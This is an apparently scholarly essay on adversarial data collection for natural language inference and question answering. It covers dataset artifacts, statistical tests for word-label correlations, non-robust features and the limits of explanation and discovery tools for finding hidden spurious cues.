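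To see whether stalls occur outside the proof, the researchers simulated the process on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, and on 50,000 examples from SNLI. They first trained a small neural network and kept only the examples it got right, which ensured that a perfect classifier existed. They then trained new networks of the same kind one after another, each time giving more weight to examples that earlier ones had missed. Averaged over 100 runs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on SNLI, the error of the networks' combined vote levelled off above zero on both datasets.

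Runs whose early classifiers shared errors in the way the proof describes tended to end with higher error (the correlations were 0.46 and 0.68 in the two simulations). This suggests that the blind spot in the proof resembles something that happens in real training. But the networks were tiny, and no people took part. Human writers can come up with cases that nobody had collected before, which giving more weight to old examples cannot do.

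### Wrong labels and a more complicated design

Label noise makes the theoretical results worse. Shirali and colleagues modelled it by giving random labels to a fixed share of cases, as might happen where annotators disagree. No classifier can reliably predict a random label, so these cases keep appearing among the errors.

If 100 of 1,000 cases have random labels and ε is 2%, the first classifier will be wrong on about 50 of the random ones and on at most 20 of the rest. Noise therefore makes up at least 71% of the errors that annotators return. After mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data, it makes up at least 41% of the next training set, up from 10%. The same problem may have spoiled Kaushik's fooling-only questions. The theorem shows that noise can remain a large part of the data for a number of rounds that depends on the ratio of noise to ε.

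The researchers also found a design whose error limit is lower. It groups rounds into blocks of three. At the end of each block, the block's three classifiers vote, and annotators look for cases that the vote gets wrong. Those cases go into the data for the next block. After three blocks, or nine rounds, a final vote combines the three blocks' votes.

If the ordinary data matches the target, the error of this hierarchical design is at most 543ε³, and it can stall at ε³/2. When ε is 1%, the upper bound is 0.054%, about half the 0.11% bound for three simple rounds. But because of the large constant, the hierarchical bound is lower only when ε is below about 2%. When ε is 5%, it is 6.8%, compared with 2.75% for the simple design. A third level would take 27 rounds, more than anyone has run. The researchers also considered building each round's corrections directly into one growing model, as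 boosting algorithms do. In theory this removes all errors, but it is either very slow or requires a calculation over every possible input.

### Why the experiment did not stall after three rounds

In the theory, annotators return every kind of error the classifier makes, in the right proportions, each round. In Wallace's experiment, the workers facing the dynamic model produced about 350 verified hypotheses per round, many of which had not fooled the model. All 20 rounds together probably revealed less than one round in the theory would. Later rounds could therefore keep helping simply by supplying more examples, a benefit the theory leaves out because it assumes unlimited data.

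The final models also differ. In the theory, progress comes from having the classifiers vote. Each classifier in the 800-case example is wrong on 2.5% of all cases, however many rounds have passed. Wallace and colleagues instead trained a single model on all the data collected so far, and that model kept improving.

The experiment's error rates were too high to test the theorem, since almost any result would have been consistent with it. RoBERTa was still wrong on 15.6% of the expert test after 20 rounds. If ε is about 15%, the theorem allows progress to continue until the error is around 0.3%, and its guarantee for three rounds is an error of 25%, which is too loose to be useful.

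Wallace and colleagues stopped at 20 rounds because accuracy on their held-out examples was leveling off. Their best RoBERTa model was still almost nine points below human accuracy on the expert test. RoBERTa may have reached its limits, or the workers may have run out of new things to say about ten paragraphs. Models from different rounds may also share a blind spot like case X, and would then keep missing the same hypotheses even though workers had reported similar errors many times. The team released its data and models, so other researchers could test these explanations.

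## Does adversarial data remove artifacts or replace them with new ones?

Adversarial data shows weaker traces of the known NLI artifacts than ordinary data does, but it has its own patterns, which come from the target model's weaknesses and from what earns writers a bonus. Cleaner data also doesn't guarantee that a model will rely less on artifacts. When Nie and colleagues added ANLI to RoBERTa's training data, the model became much better with numbers but hardly changed on tests aimed at older artifacts. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) also distinguishes bias in a dataset from bias in the trained model, and proposes a test for the second.

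### A statistical test for single words

Poliak and colleagues listed the words that predicted a label most strongly, but a word that occurs only three times can do so perfectly by chance. Gardner and colleagues proposed a test that takes frequency into account. As they see it, single words should carry no information about the label, so each word should appear with each of NLI's three labels about a third of the time. The test measures how far a word departs from that:

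z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / *n*)

p̂ is the share of the word's occurrences that carry a given label, p₀ is the expected share (1/3), and *n* is the number of occurrences. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation. Poliak and colleagues counted 108 occurrences of "sleeping" in SNLI, 88% of them in contradictions. The denominator is therefore √(0.222 / 108) = 0.045, so *z* is (0.88 − 0.333) / 0.045, or about 12.

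Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words. At the common 1% significance level, the test would flag about 280 harmless words by chance, so they divided the 1% by 28,000, which gives a threshold of about *z* = 5. A word that occurs 100 times exceeds it if 57% of its occurrences share a label, and a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 36%. The test therefore flags very common words even if they only slightly favor one label. In SNLI, the two strongest signs of a neutral hypothesis were "for" and "to", which fits Gururangan's finding that writers of neutral hypotheses tended to add a purpose.

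Models learn these slight correlations between words and labels. The researchers gave one-word inputs to an ALBERT model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* to the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher average probability for the high-*z* words than for the low-*z* words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. One-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect in real sentences may differ.

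Collecting more data in the same way does not remove an artifact. Suppose a task has two equally common labels, and a writer discards a share *r* of the examples that combine a certain word with the first label. For each remaining example that pairs the word with the second label, there are then 1 − *r* with the first, so the word appears with the second label 1 / (2 − *r*) of the time. If *r* is 20%, this proportion is 56%, however many examples the writer produces. But *z* grows with the number of occurrences, from 2.5 at 500 to 5.6 at 2,500. Larger datasets will therefore show more artifacts on this test, and comparisons are only fair between datasets of equal size.

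Hiring more writers averages out the habits that differ between them, but not the habits they all share, for example because they read the same instructions. Adversarial collection adds another shared influence, since all the writers are trying to fool the same model for the same bonus.

Gardner and colleagues did not apply their word-by-word test to adversarial data. *WANLI* (2022) applied it to an NLI dataset built with another new method, in which GPT-3 wrote examples and people revised and labeled them. This method weakened the known artifacts but introduced others. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 41.6% on the dataset, compared with 49.6% on MNLI when trained on the same number of examples. But the word-by-word test found a different set of correlations between words and labels, possibly due to patterns in GPT-3's writing.

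Artifacts can also involve features other than single words. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) computes the same statistic for word pairs, hypothesis length, word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only model.

### Known artifacts after 20 rounds

Wallace and colleagues compared their three datasets on two known artifacts and several measures of variety. For the variety measures, they cut the datasets to equal size. The table adds the label shares, which affect how to interpret the artifact measures:

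| | No model | Static model | Dynamic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only accuracy | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Share labelled "not definitely true" | 58.5% | 56.3% | 54.6% |
| Entailments among high-overlap hypotheses | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |
| Entailments among all hypotheses | 41.5% | 43.7% | 45.4% |
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different pairs of adjacent words | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
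| Similarity to the closest other example | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Mean length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |

Hypothesis-only accuracy was about six points lower on the adversarial datasets than on the ordinary data. But always answering "not definitely true" would also have scored lower on them, because their labels were closer to balanced. The hypothesis-only model beat that strategy by about 17 points on the ordinary data, 13 on the static data and 15 on the dynamic data. Adversarial writing removed some, but not most, of the information about the labels in the hypotheses. Retraining the target model after every round did not reduce it further.

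Some of that information may not be an artifact. Each dataset has about 700 hypotheses for each of the ten paragraphs, so a model can learn what a paragraph contains without seeing it. If several workers mention that Michael Faraday's mother was named Margaret, the model can judge a new hypothesis about her name. The ordinary hypotheses were shorter and simpler, which would have made their facts easier to memorize and may explain part of the six-point gap.

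The results for word overlap favour adversarial data more clearly. Among hypotheses with more than 90% word overlap with the premise, the entailment rate was 12.7 points above the dataset's average in the ordinary data, 5.5 in the static data and only 1.9 in the dynamic data. A model that relied on this shortcut would gain almost nothing from it in the dynamic data. Yet the models trained on that data did no better on HANS, which tests the same shortcut.

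The measure Wallace and colleagues used also covers only the correlation between high overlap and entailment. *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) describes the opposite side of the same bias, a correlation between low overlap and non-entailment. Writers who avoid copying words from the premise when they write entailments would weaken both correlations.

The dynamic data was the most varied on every measure, but the differences are small. Its hypotheses used 8% more distinct words and 10% more distinct word pairs than the ordinary ones. They were also 20% longer, and longer text contains more distinct words, so length alone could explain both increases. The researchers also scored how closely each example's word sequences matched those of the most similar other example in its dataset. By this score, the static data was slightly more repetitive than the ordinary data, as you'd expect if writers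 kept reusing tricks on a model that never learned them. Sentence structure became more complex over the rounds in the dynamic group but stayed about the same in the other two.

### ANLI's hypothesis-only puzzle

Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa with and without access to the premise. In this table, "all data" means SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI:

| Model and training data | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 | SNLI | MNLI, genres seen in training |
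|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, all data | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 92.6% | 91.0% |
| Hypothesis-only, all data | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| Hypothesis-only, SNLI and MNLI | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% | 71.8% | 62.0% |
| Hypothesis-only, ANLI | 51.0% | 42.6% | 41.5% | 47.0% | 51.9% |

In the first round, seeing the premise raised accuracy by 24 points. In the second and third rounds, it added only 2.6 and 1.6 points. These smaller gains could be due to chance because the test sets have only 1,000 and 1,200 examples.

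The researchers considered two explanations for why even the best models could not beat a guess based on the hypothesis alone. Either the tests were very hard or the training data was poor. They rejected the second explanation because RoBERTa trained only on ANLI did well on MNLI, and concluded that the tests were very hard. They described the hypothesis-only models as slightly better than chance and attributed this to annotators' remaining habits, such as using more negation in contradictions.

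But the test's difficulty cannot explain why a model that never sees the premise scores 46.3% when guessing would give 33%. Something in the hypotheses must predict the label. The model can't have learned these cues from the older datasets, because a hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MNLI did no better than guessing in any round. One trained only on ANLI scored between 41.5% and 51.0%, so ANLI's training data apparently contains new cues that also predict labels in its test sets.

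World knowledge may account for some of this. RoBERTa's pretraining data included Wikipedia, so the model could sometimes recognize a false statement about an article's subject if it had retained the article's content. This explanation is less likely for the third round, where most of the test passages came from other sources and the model still scored 42.8%.

ANLI's training data also seems to have kept some of the old cues. The hypothesis-only model trained on ANLI scored 47.0% on SNLI and 51.9% on MNLI, where guessing the most common label gives about 35%. Failed attempts to fool the target model are a likely source, since the old cues may often have helped it answer them correctly. The test sets contain only examples the target model got wrong, so a low hypothesis-only score on them is weak evidence that the training data is free of such cues.

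New cues and hard tests could both be part of the answer. Similar accuracy between the full and hypothesis-only models also doesn't prove that the full model ignored the premise, because the two may have got different examples right. Researchers could check this by splitting ANLI's test sets into parts that are easy and hard for the hypothesis-only model, as Gururangan and colleagues did with SNLI's. If the full model did well only on the easy part, it would be relying on cues in the hypothesis.

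### Which weaknesses did training on ANLI repair?

Nie and colleagues also tested their models on SNLI-Hard, the hard part of Gururangan's split, and on the NLI stress tests. The stress tests are sets of examples that other researchers generated by rule, each aimed at one weakness. The following table shows what adding ANLI did for RoBERTa. Where a test has two versions, based on MNLI's familiar and new genres, the scores are for the familiar ones:

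| Test | SNLI, MNLI and FEVER | With ANLI added | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical reasoning | 62.1% | 80.6% | +18.5 |
| Antonyms | 81.6% | 85.9% | +4.3 |
| Length | 88.0% | 88.4% | +0.4 |
| Negation | 61.9% | 62.2% | +0.3 |
| SNLI-Hard | 84.5% | 84.7% | +0.2 |
| Spelling errors | 86.2% | 86.3% | +0.1 |
| Word overlap | 67.9% | 67.4% | −0.5 |

The paper lists negation and word overlap among the tests for which ANLI seemed particularly useful, but RoBERTa's scores don't support this. All the new models did much better on these two tests than the older model the paper used for comparison, but RoBERTa did so even without ANLI, so the improvement comes mainly from the stronger model.

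The two clear gains are in handling numbers and antonyms, which ANLI gave the model a lot of practice in. Its writers often put numbers in their hypotheses, and antonyms are an easy way to write a contradiction without using "not". Scores changed by half a point or less on SNLI-Hard, negation and word overlap, the tests that come closest to measuring reliance on known artifacts. Training on ANLI seems to have taught the model skills it lacked without making it much less dependent on shortcuts.

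One reason may be that the shortcuts were still in the training data. The researchers added ANLI to SNLI, MNLI and FEVER without removing anything, so a model could still use the old shortcuts on most of its training examples. Testing a model trained only on ANLI would have shown whether the mixture was the problem.

The researchers also tuned each model on a test's development set before scoring it on that test. They did this for both versions of RoBERTa, so the comparison is fair, but the tuning may have hidden differences in how the models behave without it.

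### New patterns in ANLI

To find out what ANLI tests, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, had a linguist label all 3,200 development examples with the kinds of inference they require. An example could have several labels. A second expert labelled 200 of them, and the last column gives the two experts' agreement as Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect:

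| Kind of example | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical reasoning | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% | 0.68 |
| Negation | 5.6% | 9.8% | 15.8% | 0.73 |
| Wordplay | 2.0% | 5.7% | 5.5% | 0.18 |
| More than one reasonable label | 2.8% | 4.0% | 7.6% | 0.19 |

The figures for numbers and negation are fairly reliable. Those for wordplay and ambiguous labels depend heavily on one person's judgment.

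Writers could earn the bonus efficiently by using numbers. The passages contained many dates, the target model handled them badly, and changing a year or working out someone's age takes only a few seconds. A writer who fooled the model this way once had good reason to try it again on the next passage.

Having many examples about numbers is an artifact only if numbers also predict the label, as they did in ANLI. Labels were balanced in the first round's development set, but only 17% of the roughly 408 numerical examples were neutral. Applying the single-word test to this category gives a *z* of about −7. A model could do better than chance by ruling out "neutral" whenever the hypothesis contains a number. The linguist who labelled the category also saw the premise, so the category does not depend on the hypothesis alone, but numbers are a plausible source of the new cues.

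Adversarial collection rewards tricks as much as thoughtful examples. One third-round hypothesis reads "Raw is not an anagram of war", about a passage that mentions a wrestling show called Raw. In the second round, a writer claimed that the film *Toolbox Murders* was both 41 and 15 years old, because the original came out in 1978 and a remake in 2004. Verifiers accepted this as an entailment in 2019, but the same sentence is false in 2026. Examples like these fool models, but learning to solve them has little to do with ordinary inference.

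The bonus also encourages ambiguous examples, and ANLI's check removes only some of them. If each verifier has a 50% chance of siding with the writer, half of these examples pass. The first two verifiers both side with the writer a quarter of the time. They split half the time, and the third then sides with the writer in half of those cases. As models improve and clear errors become harder to find, ambiguous examples can make up a growing share of the remaining examples. Agreement among the verifiers fell slightly over the three rounds, from 0.72 to 0.69 to 0.68 on a similar scale, which fits this explanation.

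### New patterns in question answering

The randomized experiment by Kaushik and colleagues allows a cleaner comparison, because all the writers worked from the same pool of passages. The researchers counted the first words of the questions in three held-out sets of 1,130 questions, built around BERT in the same way as the training sets:

| First word | Ordinary | Random adversarial | Fooling-only |
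|---|---|---|---|
| What | 416 | 492 | 587 |
| Who | 220 | 182 | 159 |
| When | 148 | 103 | 50 |

The sets built around ELECTRA also had more "what" questions and fewer about dates. Kaushik and colleagues suggested that the models were good at finding dates and names, and that writers noticed this and stopped asking for them.

However, keeping only the questions that fooled BERT could produce the same shift even if writers never changed what they asked. BERT had answered about a third of the random adversarial questions correctly. That set contains 103 "when" questions, so they must have made up about 18% of the questions BERT got right, compared with 13% of the ordinary questions. Writers facing BERT apparently kept asking "when" questions, but BERT could answer most of them, so few reached the fooling-only set. If so, also keeping a representative sample of the questions BERT answered correctly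 would correct much of the imbalance.

The evidence on numerical reasoning is less consistent. In the BERT experiment, it was necessary for 7 of 100 ordinary questions, 18 of 100 random adversarial questions and 11 of 100 fooling-only questions. In the ELECTRA experiment, the figures were 10, 9 and 8. BERT may have been weaker than ELECTRA at numerical reasoning, but the samples are too small to be sure.

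Some workers asked about the text of the passage rather than its subject, although the instructions told them not to. One worker asked for the number that was "one digit less than the largest number in the passage". The checkers caught most of these questions, but some stayed in the final data. The bonus again explains why workers were tempted, because a question like this works on any passage with numbers and requires no understanding of the subject.

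### Do later rounds correct the imbalance?

Williams and colleagues describe how repeated rounds could solve this problem. If the first model is bad with numbers, writers will fill the first round with numerical examples. The next model trains on that data and improves, so writers have less success with numbers and move on to other kinds of examples. The fall in numerical examples from 40.8% to 20.3% appears to support this.

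Most of the fall, however, is due to a change in the passages. The first two rounds used only Wikipedia, and the share of numerical examples barely moved between them. The third round added other sources, which contain far fewer numbers. According to Williams and colleagues, numerical reasoning was necessary for 39.7% of the Wikipedia examples but only 17.2% of those from news and 3.5% of those from fiction. The Wikipedia figure implies 873 numerical examples, about 793 of them from the first two rounds. The remaining 80 or so make up 40% of the third round's 200 Wikipedia examples. So on Wikipedia passages, numerical examples were as common among the model's errors in the third round as in the first.

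The model improved with numbers on the stress test, but retraining didn't push writers towards different weaknesses in the way the argument predicts. Writers found fewer errors of every kind in the later rounds, and numerical errors became rarer at about the same pace as the others. Negation rose from 5.6% to 9.8% of examples between the two Wikipedia rounds. RoBERTa's score on the negation stress test barely changed after training on ANLI, so writers may have found a weakness that more examples didn't fix.

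Other results are more favourable to repeated rounds. In the 20-round study, word overlap predicted entailment less well in the dynamic data than in the static data. On ANLI, hypothesis-only accuracy fell from 49.7% in the first round to 42.8% in the third, although the greater variety of passages may have contributed. Retraining can weaken a cue that the model learns to handle, but the procedure does not stop writers from introducing another.

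The alternative is to limit what writers can choose. Kaushik and colleagues suggested giving them existing questions to edit, which should keep the mix of topics closer to the original, though writers could still make the same edit every time. Gardner and colleagues suggested assigning writers random words to include in their text. This would address word-level artifacts more directly, because a word that writers must use with every label is less likely to predict any one label.

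## Can people expose cues that they cannot perceive?

People can expose cues that they cannot perceive, but only by accident. A writer who notices that a model treats "nobody" as a sign of contradiction can deliberately use the word in an entailment example. Writers cannot plan such an attack on a cue they haven't noticed, and datasets contain some cues that people cannot see at all. Writers can still happen to produce examples in which a hidden cue points to the wrong label, and rewarding them for model errors selects for those examples. But these accidents are rarer when the cue is more reliable, which limits how well adversarial collection can find shortcuts nobody has thought of. Tools that explain a model's decisions could in principle make hidden cues visible, though people using them in controlled tests often missed cues they had not been looking for.

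### Cues that escape notice

The clearest cases come from image recognition, where a network may misclassify a photo after someone changes its pixels by amounts too small to see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that such changes work because they alter real patterns in the data that predict the label but mean nothing to people.

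Their definitions use a task with two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature *f* is any function that turns an image *x* into a number. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, so that on average, for some positive number ρ,

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ

A useful feature is also robust if it still predicts the label after an adversary has made the worst small change δ to every image. For some positive γ,

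E[min *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ

where the minimum is over all the changes the adversary may make. Useful features that fail this second condition are "non-robust".

To test how much a network can learn from non-robust features, the researchers altered the training photos in CIFAR-10, which show ten kinds of object. They picked a new class for each photo at random, changed the pixels slightly until a trained network assigned the photo to that class, and relabelled the photo with it. To a person, the altered photos look mislabelled, such as a dog labelled "cat". Yet a new network trained only on these photos classified 63.3% of ordinary test photos correctly. Training on the original data gave 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%.

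The altered pixels may have carried a little visible information about the new class. To address this, a second version of the experiment gives every photo of one class the same wrong label, for example by labeling all dogs as cats. Learning from the visible content would then lead the network to wrong answers, but the network still scored 43.7%.

These patterns also occur in the ordinary test photos, so they count as spurious only if the task is to recognise objects the way people do. Some imperceptible attacks don't use patterns in the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of a particular trained network. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are entangled with features people can see, so they may be less foreign to people than they seem.

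Traces left by cameras and image software are more clearly spurious. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found that these traces are related to what a photo shows. In LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, photos of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photos of plots of land. To measure the effect on a model, the researchers assigned one of 22 JPEG compression settings to each class in ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photos. They then varied how often a photo received its class's setting instead of a random one.

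The more strongly the compression setting was linked to class, the more the trained network relied on compression traces. Strong links lowered its accuracy on the original test photos. But when the researchers compressed the test photos like the training photos, accuracy rose as the link grew stronger. An ordinary test set would therefore have hidden the problem, just as MNLI's test set hid models' reliance on word overlap.

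People can miss a cue in text when it is spread over many words. Suppose a text has one of two labels, and each of its 101 words independently points to the correct one 55% of the time. Few people would notice so слight a correlation in any single word, but a majority vote of all 101 would be right about 84% of the time. The correct label would win by ten words on average, so a writer would typically have to reverse five or six words to change the result. Real words aren't independent, so the combined signal is weaker than this. Still, Gardner and colleagues' experiment with one-word inputs showed that models learn slight correlations between words and labels.

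### Do people know why a model failed?

An adversarial example is valid even if its writer is wrong about why it worked. But a writer who wants to attack the same weakness again needs a roughly correct idea of what it is. Nie and colleagues collected such ideas from ANLI's writers, who explained why they thought their examples had worked. For a first-round passage about an assassinated Mexican journalist, one writer fooled BERT with the entailment "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia" and suggested that the system had not recognised the phrase "laid waste".

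That is plausible and easy to check. If BERT gave the right answer after someone replaced "laid waste to" with "killed", the phrase was probably the problem. No study appears to have tested the ANLI explanations in this way. Williams and colleagues examined the explanations' length and most common words. Their labels for types of inference don't show why the model failed, because they record what a person needs to work out the right answer. For example, the model may have failed on an example that requires arithmetic because of its word overlap.

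The closest available evidence is about images. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, asked 15 computer science students to describe where an object-detection model failed. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 photos and wrote one hypothesis per group, such as that the model misses broccoli on pizza. The researchers then collected new photos that matched each description. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the same kind of object in general. They found enough photos to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses:

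| How the photos were chosen | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot, a tool that groups similar errors | 49% |
| Domino, another such tool | 73% |
| All conditions | 51% |

A hypothesis that fitted most of the photos was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted fewer. Three students who saw the same tool-produced group of photos all gave the same explanation only 25% of the time.

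Adversarial writers have an advantage over these students because they can try out an idea and see the model's answer. But the students had an easier task, since they were looking at everyday objects and only had to say where the model failed, not why. Even so, most of their hypotheses about random errors were wrong. People's explanations of a model's errors are therefore best treated as guesses until someone tests them.

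### Breaking a hidden cue by accident

A simple calculation shows what writers can achieve without noticing a cue. It is an invented illustration, not a result from any study.

Suppose a task has two labels, and a hidden cue points to the correct one in 90% of the examples that people write. The model relies only on this cue. Writers trying to fool the model don't know about the cue, so it still points to the correct label in 90% of their examples, and the model gets those right. The model gets the other 10% wrong, and in all of these the cue points to the wrong label. Selecting the model's errors therefore finds examples that contradict the cue, even though nobody perceived it. Adversarial filtering applies the same principle to existing examples.

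Now take 1,000 ordinary examples. The cue agrees with the label in 900 and contradicts it in 100. Adding 800 fooling examples brings the second number up to 900 as well, and the cue no longer predicts anything. At one success in ten, that takes about 8,000 attempts. In general, if there are *N* ordinary examples and the cue agrees with the label in a share *a* of them, then

fooling examples needed = *N*(2*a* − 1)

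attempts needed = *N*(2*a* − 1) / (1 − *a*)

The last column of this table shows how often a writer with ten tries per context, as in ANLI's later rounds, would succeed at least once:

| Cue agrees with label | Fooling examples needed | Attempts needed | Success within ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 500 | 99% |
| 75% | 500 | 2,000 | 94% |
| 90% | 800 | 8,000 | 65% |
| 99% | 980 | 98,000 | 10% |

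Writers who produce counterexamples by accident can balance a weak cue with relatively few attempts, but not a strong one. For a cue that is right 99% of the time, balancing just 1,000 ordinary examples this way would take more than half as many attempts as ANLI's writers made in all three rounds.

Wrong labels make strong cues even harder to break, because mislabeled examples tend to show up as apparent model errors. If writers mislabel 2% of their examples, about two-thirds of the apparent errors would come from wrong labels with the 99% cue, but fewer than one in six with the 90% cue. Checking labels therefore matters most when writers rarely succeed.

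The result also depends on which examples the researchers use for training:

- If they keep every attempt, nothing changes. The cue agrees with the label in 90% of all attempts, just as it did in the ordinary data. ANLI's training set kept the failed attempts, so it would do nothing about a cue like this unless the researchers gave the verified errors extra weight.
- If they keep only the fooling examples, they reverse the cue. It now contradicts the label every time, and a model can learn to do the opposite of what it suggests. Such a model would be right on only 10% of ordinary examples. It would score 100% on a test made entirely of fooling examples, so that test could not reveal the problem.
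- If they mix fooling and ordinary examples, the proportions matter. One mixture in *Beat the AI* combined about 88,000 SQuAD questions with 10,000 that had fooled a model. Even if a 90% cue had been wrong in all 10,000, it would still have agreed with the label in 81% of the mixture.

Dynamic collection can correct a reversal. A retrained model that followed the reversed cue would fail on nine out of ten blind attempts, so the next round would quickly supply examples that correct it.

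People can expose a cue they cannot perceive only if the cue has exceptions. If a cue matches the label in everything people write, no number of attempts will expose it. The same is true if the cue is in material they can't change. For example, if a hospital takes all its X-rays of young children on one machine, people who test a model on that hospital's images will never find a young child's X-ray without the machine's traces. They would need images from somewhere else.

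Visible weaknesses cause another problem, because writers are paid for any error and will exploit whichever weakness is easiest. Suppose the model in the example also handles numbers badly, regardless of the hidden cue, and 90% of the fooling examples exploit this. In those examples, the hidden cue still agrees with the label 90% of the time. Of 800 fooling examples, only about 152 would contradict the cue, and adding all 800 to the ordinary data would lower the cue's agreement with the label from 90% to just 86%. The many numerical examples in ANLI suggest that this scenario is realistic. Retraining helps only if it repairs the visible weakness.

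Real writers may do better than the blind writers in the calculation. A writer who uses the model's probabilities to guide revisions, as ANLI's writers could, might gradually weaken a cue spread over many words without knowing that it exists.

The smaller randomized experiment by Bartolo and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many successful attacks are accidental. Questions written with no model present fooled ELECTRA about a third as often as adversarial ones. If the adversarial writers fooled it by accident at the same rate, about a third of their successes would have happened without trying. The other two-thirds would have come from trying, though the writers did not necessarily understand the weakness they exploited.

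### Do explanations help people find unknown cues?

An explanation tool could make a hidden cue visible, and writers could then attack it deliberately. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether such tools reveal hidden cues by building cues into image datasets. The cues were a small text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, each linked to one class. They called a model cue-reliant if adding the cue to images of other classes made the model predict the linked class more than 85% of the time.

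In the main user study, 200 people judged a model that classified dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad highlights the pixels that influenced a decision. TCAV measures how much a decision depends on a concept the user specifies, such as stripes. The third method lists the training examples that most influenced the decision.

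The researchers warned one randomly chosen group that the model might rely on spurious cues, and told the other group nothing. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Cue-reliant model, no warning | Cue-reliant model, warning |
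|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations rated the cue-reliant model 3 instead of 4. The explanations seem to have made them more hesitant, but a 3 is the middle of the scale, not a rejection. Even with a warning, only the group using concepts clearly rejected the model. Concepts are also of limited use for discovery, because someone has to think of the right concept before the method can test it.

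Highlighted pixels can also raise false alarms. When the researchers showed dog photos with a tag to models that did not rely on tags, the highlighting still closely matched a map of the tag alone. Similarity scores for the four highlighting methods tested ranged from 0.73 to 0.81, and the researchers considered anything above 0.75 high. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background, the cue most like the hidden ones at issue here, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

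*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It proposes a common measure for comparing different kinds of explanation. This measure can show that explanations contain information about a cue, but people still have to recognise the cue.

Another approach is to generate an image that triggers the model's error, which does not require a dataset containing the cue. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in an image classifier. For example, a smiley-face sticker caused it to label an image "bullfrog", the texture of elephant skin caused the label "ice cream", and a fork anywhere in a photo could cause the label "cicada". They planted each trigger by altering or relabelling between one in 3,000 and one in 1,500 training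 images.

Nine tools then generated images meant to reveal the triggers. The researchers divided 1,000 people into ten groups. Nine groups each saw images from a different tool, and the tenth saw images from all nine. For each trigger, participants chose from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single tool enabled people to identify the triggers more than half the time. Combining all the tools gave the best result, but not by a statistically significant margin. None of the tools reliably revealed the four triggers that changed the texture or style of the whole image.

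The test was easier than finding a real hidden cue because the researchers had deliberately chosen triggers that people could recognise, the correct answer was always among the options, and planted triggers tend to have an unusually strong effect on a model. The poor results don't prove that the tools would fail in practice, but they are a reason not to assume that the tools would find subtler cues.

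### Automated searches for cues

More recent tools automate more of the search. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are especially good at finding unknown concepts, including spurious correlations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks down another model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. Unlike a method such as TCAV, it does not require anyone to name the concept in advance.

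Two studies from September 2026 report discoveries of this kind. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps the connections between concepts inside an image classifier and searches for concepts that the model uses to predict a class but that rarely occur with it in unbiased data. Without any human labelling, it found spurious cues for two ImageNet classes, freight cars and hummingbirds. These examples show that the method can find such cues, but not how many it misses.

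*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) provides more evidence about misses because the researchers planted the cues themselves, creating five spurious correlations in audio datasets. The classifiers learned shortcuts in four cases. The tool clearly identified three of them, but in the fourth it reported a continuous sound when the cue was wind. It raised no false alarms for models that had not learned a shortcut. People did much worse with the earlier image tools, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

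For text, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated both the search for cues and the test of whether a model relies on them:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another.
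3. A second language model rewrites examples to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label the same, and a third checks the result. If the classifier then gives the associated label a lower probability, it was probably relying on the pattern.

The ANLI writers' explanations never received a check like this last step. People inspected 100 of the accepted rewrites and found that the label was still correct in 94.

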